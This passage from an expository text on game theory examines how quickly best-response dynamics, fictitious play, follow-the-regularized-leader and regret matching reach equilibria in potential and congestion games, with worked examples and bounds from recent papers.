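If an approximate equilibrium is enough, we no longer need to restrict the players' strategies. Giannakopoulos (2024), in *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games*, proves that any sequence of $(1+\varepsilon)$-moves reaches a $(1+\varepsilon)$-approximate equilibrium in expected polynomial time. (An FPTAS is an approximation method that can get as close as we like, in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.)

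The proof is short. Let $c_{\min}$ be the smallest delay in the game. All delays are between 0 and 1, so the potential is at most $nm$. Every player pays at least $c_{\min}$, so a $(1+\varepsilon)$-move saves more than $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,c_{\min}$. The number of moves is therefore less than

$$\left(1 + \frac1\varepsilon\right)\frac{nm}{c_{\min}}.$$

There are $nm$ random delays, and the probability that at least one of them is below $t$ is at most $nm\phi t$. For example, with 100 players, 20 resources and $\phi = 10$, all delays are above 1/40,000 with probability at least one half. If they are, play with a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ ends within 880 million moves.

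This doesn't yet give a limit on the average, because the average of $1/c_{\min}$ can be infinite. Very rarely, a delay is so close to zero that the formula allows an astronomical number of moves. But play can never take more than $(n+1)^m$ moves, since the potential depends only on the number of users of each resource and never repeats a value. Even this exponential cap is enough. The probability that the formula allows more than $t$ moves falls in proportion to $1/t$, so its contribution to the average grows only with the logarithm of the cap. The expected number of moves is at most

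$$\phi\left(1+\frac1\varepsilon\right) n^2 m^2 (m+1)\ln(nm) + 1,$$

or about 70 billion in the example.

Giannakopoulos also treats other kinds of delay. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limits are:

| Delays | Random numbers | Expected number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary positive | Every delay | $\phi\, n^2 m^3/\varepsilon$ |
| Step functions with $D$ jumps in total | Size of each jump | $\phi\, n m D^2/\varepsilon$ |
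| Polynomials of fixed degree $d$ | Every non-zero coefficient | $\phi\, n^{d+1} m^3/\varepsilon$ |
| Equal shares of a fixed cost | Each resource's fixed cost | $\phi\, n m^3/\varepsilon$ |

For polynomials, coefficients of zero receive no noise, so a linear delay doesn't acquire a quadratic term.

A similar argument works for cut games on any graph. A player who can gain by switching has at least one unsatisfied edge, so the player's cost is at least $w$, the smallest absolute edge weight. With $m$ edges, play with $(1+\varepsilon)$-moves therefore ends within $(1 + 1/\varepsilon)\,m/w$ moves. So in noisy cut games, approximate play takes polynomially many moves on every graph. Whether exact play does too is still an open question.

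The worst-case proofs that approximate equilibria are hard to find need delays that differ by exponentially large factors. In Scheder and Tantow's game with 100 clauses and $\alpha = 2$, the smallest positive delay is about $6 \times 10^{-48}$ when the largest is scaled to 1. Random delays are almost never that small unless $\phi$ is enormous.

The noise can also change what an approximate equilibrium means. If a player's costs are around $10^{-20}$ and the noise is around one thousandth, almost all of that player's new cost is noise. It may then be impossible to tell from an approximate equilibrium of the noisy game whether this player was satisfied in the original game.

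### Potential games drawn at random

We can also drop the adversary altogether. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) defines a random potential game as one where the potential of every state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

Such games have very many equilibria. With 100 players and two strategies each, a state has 100 neighbouring states, one for each player who could switch. It is an equilibrium if its potential is lower than that of all 100 neighbours, which is true of about one state in 101.

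These games differ greatly from cut games or road networks. When one player switches, the new state's potential is unrelated to the old state's, and describing the game requires a separate number for every state. In a cut game, a few edge weights determine the potential of every state, which is why one player's move can restart a long sequence of moves by others.

*Complexity and Optimality of the Best Response Algorithm in Random Potential Games* (Durand and Gaujal, 2016) compares the average case with the worst case. With $N$ players and $A$ strategies each, best-response play can take $N A^{N-1}$ steps, or about $6 \times 10^{31}$ for 100 players with two strategies. In a random game, the average number of steps grows only in proportion to $N$. In most of these steps, a player checks the alternatives and keeps the same strategy. Play therefore visits few different states, on average about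 $\ln N$ plus a constant, where $\ln N$ is about 4.6 for 100 players.

A rough calculation for two strategies explains the logarithm. After an improving move, the new potential is a random value among those lower than the old one, so each move typically divides the share of states with a still lower potential by about $e$, or 2.7. After about $\ln N$ moves, that share is $1/N$, and a state with $N$ neighbours has a good chance of being an equilibrium. Durand and Gaujal also prove that no other local search method finds an equilibrium of a random potential game faster than best-response play.

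## Do players who learn from averages do better than players who best-respond?

So far, players have reacted only to the current state. They could instead learn from all earlier rounds, for example by assuming that the others will keep acting as they have on average. Learning can be slow even in two-player games, where best-response play is always quick. If each player has $m$ strategies, there are only $m^2$ states, so players who move one at a time make fewer than $m^2$ moves.

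*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) represents each of the $2m$ strategies as a point, with an arrow to the other player's best reply. If both players always receive the same payoff and no two replies tie, the only loops are between the two strategies of a pure equilibrium. Play that follows the arrows therefore ends within $2m$ moves, which is an even lower limit. If a learning rule takes exponentially many rounds in such a game, the rule itself must be causing the delay.

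### Fictitious play

The oldest of these rules is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1949. In each round, both players choose a best response to the frequencies with which the other has played each strategy so far. If $A_{ij}$ is the payoff for row $i$ and column $j$, and $j_s$ is the column played in round $s$, the row player in round $t$ chooses the row with the highest score

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} A_{i\,j_s}.$$

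The score of row $i$ is what the player would have earned by always playing it against the other player's past moves. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that the frequencies of play approach an equilibrium in every potential game, but they did not prove how quickly.

It can take longer than exponentially many rounds, as Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*. Their smallest example with a full spiral has four strategies per player, and both players receive the payoff in the table:

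| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs from 1 to 7 form a spiral, and each shares a row or column with the next. Players who start at payoff 1 and best-respond one at a time reach 7, the only equilibrium, in six moves. Fictitious play goes through the same states but waits longer and longer in each (ties go to the lower-numbered strategy):

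| Payoff | First round | Lead of the old strategy | Rounds before the next switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 11 | 27 | 27 |
| 5 | 38 | 136 | 136 |
| 6 | 174 | 815 | 816 |
| 7 | 990 | – | – |

When the row player switches to row 2 in round 174, column 2's score is 815 and column 3's is zero, because column 3 has a payoff of zero outside row 2. From then on, column 3's score rises by 7 per round and column 2's by 6, so the scores are equal after 815 rounds and column 3 is ahead after one more.

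The same happens at every switch. If $T_k$ is the number of rounds at payoff $k$, then, apart from an extra round for some ties,

$$T_k = (k-1)(T_{k-1} + T_{k-2}),$$

because the old strategy has earned $k-1$ in every round of the previous two states. With six strategies per player, fictitious play needs about 4.6 million rounds to reach the equilibrium state, compared with ten best responses. With eight, it needs over 100 billion. For $m$ strategies, Panageas and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $4^m\big((m/2-2)!\big)^4$, however the players break ties. A sufficiently close approximation takes as long, since it must put almost all the probability on the highest payoff.

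The slow cut games need exponentially large weights, but the largest payoff here is only $2m-1$. Instead, the scores delay play because they build up to large values over time.

Fictitious play can also be slow in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, November 2026) constructs a zero-sum game in which the distance from equilibrium after $t$ rounds shrinks only in proportion to $t^{-1/k}$, so halving the distance takes about $2^k$ times as many rounds.

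### Follow the regularized leader

Under fictitious play, a player switches completely as soon as one score overtakes another. *Follow the regularized leader* makes the change more gradual. If $U_t$ is the list of a player's scores after $t$ rounds, the player next uses the probabilities $x$ that maximise

$$\langle x, U_t\rangle - \frac{1}{\eta}R(x).$$

The first term is the average score under these probabilities. The second penalizes concentrating on a few strategies, and the learning rate $\eta$ controls the strength of this penalty. In the best-known version, *multiplicative weights*, the probability of each strategy is proportional to $e^{\eta U}$, where $U$ is that strategy's score. As $\eta$ grows, the rule approaches fictitious play.

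With a suitable learning rate, the rule guarantees that the player's average payoff eventually comes close to what the best single strategy would have earned, whatever the other players do. Rules with this guarantee, which fictitious play lacks, are called *no-regret* rules.

The guarantee doesn't make play reach an equilibrium quickly. In January 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, proved two lower bounds:

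- With **two players** and $m$ strategies each, follow the regularized leader can take $2^{\Omega(m\log m)}$ rounds to get within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium, where $1/\varepsilon$ is only polynomial in $m$. This **exponential** bound holds for every penalty that treats all strategies alike. The learning rate may be constant or shrink like $1/t^a$ for any $a$ below 1.
- With **$n$ players** and two strategies each, fictitious play can take $2^{\Omega(2^n)}$ rounds, which is **doubly exponential** in the number of players. Whether this also holds for follow the regularized leader with a small learning rate is an open question.

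The first proof adapts the spiral. The second replaces it with a "snake", a path through the states where one player's switch can lead from one state on the path to another only if the two are next to each other on it. With three players, one snake is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. Every player receives 1 in the first state, 2 in the second and so on up to 5, and 0 in the three states off the snake. With $n$ players, a snake can contain a constant fraction of the $2^n$ states.

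Players who best-respond one at a time also have to follow the whole snake, but they make only one move per state. Fictitious play spends at least $(k-1)!$ rounds in the $k$-th state before moving on, which is over $10^{17}$ rounds for the twentieth state. The payoff table has $2^n$ entries, so best-response play is fast relative to the size of the table, while fictitious play is exponentially slow even relative to that size.

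### Why forgetting helps

Suppose a player's first strategy has a payoff of 1 and the second has a payoff of 0 for 1,000 rounds, and then the payoffs swap. Under follow-the-regularized-leader with a quadratic penalty and $\eta = 0.1$, the player still plays the second strategy with probability zero for another 990 rounds, until its total payoff is within 10 of the first's.

Under *projected gradient ascent*, the player instead shifts the current probabilities towards the strategy that currently has the higher payoff, then corrects them so that they are non-negative and sum to 1. With the same $\eta$, the switch takes 20 rounds, whether the first strategy had been better for a thousand rounds or a million. The correction discards any lead beyond what is needed to give the first strategy a probability of 1.

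Multiplicative weights can also be calculated from the current probabilities, but those probabilities still depend on past payoffs. A strategy that has done badly for a long time has a tiny probability, so the exponential bound still applies.

Gradient methods can reach approximate equilibria even when players learn little from each round. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues, 2023) studies players who see only the delays on the resources they use. With $n$ players and $r$ resources, its no-regret rule gets within $\varepsilon$ of a mixed equilibrium in at most on the order of $n^{6.5}r^7/\varepsilon^5$ rounds. This bound doesn't depend on the number of strategies, which in a road network can be exponential in the number of roads.

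### Regret matching

A player's *regret* for a strategy is how much more that strategy would have earned in total than the player actually did. Under *regret matching*, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, the player updates the regret $r_a$ for each strategy $a$ after every round and then chooses new probabilities:

$$r_a \leftarrow r_a + u_a - \langle x,u\rangle, \qquad x_a = \frac{\max(r_a,0)}{\sum_b \max(r_b,0)}.$$

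Here $u_a$ is the payoff strategy $a$ would have given in the last round, and $\langle x,u\rangle$ is the player's expected payoff. If the regrets are 30, 10 and −20, the next probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The player doesn't have to choose a learning rate. If no regret is positive, the player keeps the previous probabilities.

Regret matching can be exponentially slow too. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) add a row and a column to a version of the spiral and prove that two players can need $m^{\Omega(m)}$ rounds to get within $1/(2m)$ of an equilibrium. A similar bound holds if the players start by choosing uniformly at random. Because regret accumulates, a strategy that would have earned 5 less in each of a million rounds has a regret of −5 million. If it then becomes better by 1 per round,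 the player ignores it for another five million rounds, until its regret reaches zero.

During such a wait, the players have low regret, because the better strategy would still have earned less over the whole history. In these games, regret matching gets within $\varepsilon$ of a *coarse correlated equilibrium* in on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, meaning that no player could have gained more than $\varepsilon$ per round on average by always playing one fixed strategy against the others' recorded play. But regret matching can take $\exp(\Omega(1/\varepsilon))$ rounds to get within $\varepsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium.

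*Regret matching+*, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014 and strong poker programs later used, removes the exponential delay with a small change. It resets every negative regret to zero after each round, so a strategy that becomes better gains positive regret immediately, no matter how badly it did before.

### Updating only when the gain is large enough

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization* (August 2026), combine regret matching+ with an additive threshold. Players take turns, and a player updates only if a best response would gain more than $\varepsilon$. If all regrets start at zero, play reaches an additive $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, within

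$$1 + \frac{\sqrt{m(m-1)}\,\Delta^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

cycles of turns, where $m$ is the largest number of strategies any player has and $\Delta$ is the range of the potential. The proof has three steps:

1. If a best response would gain $g$ and the player's regrets add up to $s$ after the update, the update raises the player's expected payoff by at least $g^2/s$. The expected potential rises by the same amount.
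2. Regrets can't grow much without raising the potential. Each update increases the square root of the sum of the squared regrets by at most $\sqrt{m-1}$ times the gain. Since all gains together are at most $\Delta$, the sum $s$ never exceeds $\sqrt{m(m-1)}\,\Delta$.
3. Every update therefore raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon^2/\big(\sqrt{m(m-1)}\,\Delta\big)$, and play stops once a full cycle passes without an update.

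With ten strategies, $\Delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about 95,000 cycles. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues earlier proved a limit of $1 + (m\Delta)^2/\varepsilon^4$ for the same rule, which is about 10 billion. They allowed for regrets that grow with the square root of the number of rounds, and asked whether regrets could grow this way in a potential game. The second step shows that they can't when players take turns.

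The threshold keeps the number of changes low, as it does for best responses, but it helps only if players don't have to wait too long between changes. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues show that any no-regret rule with a similar threshold gets within $2\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium, but their upper bound is $\exp(O(1/\varepsilon^2))$ rounds because the wait for the next change can be several times as long as all the play so far. Their two-player lower bound for follow the regularized leader also holds with the threshold.

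Simple best responses have a better guarantee than any of these learning rules. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, players who switch to a best response whenever they can gain more than $\varepsilon$ stop within 100 moves. An update under regret matching+ may achieve only part of the available gain, so its limit on the number of updates grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. However, ordinary regret matching+, without a threshold, has the no-regret guarantee even against players who follow some other rule.

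In simulations from *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, players who all best-responded at once reached equilibria substantially faster than players who used gradient-based learning, with comparable payoffs. These games had at least three players and were approximately potential games. But with two players and many strategies, simultaneous best responses usually end up alternating between two states that are each one move away from the same two equilibria.

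### What "an exponential rate" means

Some papers prove that best-response play converges "at an exponential rate", which sounds like the slow results above but means that play approaches equilibrium quickly. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, study players who continuously shift their probabilities $x$ towards a best response:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \mathrm{BR}(x) - x.$$

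When players learn from averages, in almost every potential game and from almost every starting point, their distance to equilibrium at time $t$ is provably at most $c\,e^{-t}$ for some constant $c$. The exceptions are necessary because play can reach a mixed equilibrium and stay there for any length of time before moving on.

The proof in *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Swenson and Kar, 2017) shows that the best responses settle on one pure equilibrium at some time $\tau$. From then on, $x$ moves straight towards that equilibrium, and the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of $e$ in each unit of time. The theorem doesn't limit $\tau$, and the constant $c$ contains a factor of $e^\tau$. The lower bounds for fictitious play apply to the time before the best responses settle.

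The two kinds of result also use different time scales. In round $t$ of fictitious play, the average moves only $1/t$ of the way towards the latest choice, so one unit of continuous time corresponds to multiplying the number of rounds by about $e$. The 990 rounds in the game with four strategies correspond to about 6.9 units of time, and the 4.6 million rounds with six strategies to about 15.3. Once play has settled, a distance that shrinks like $e^{-s}$ over $s$ units of continuous time shrinks only like $1/t$ over $t$ rounds.
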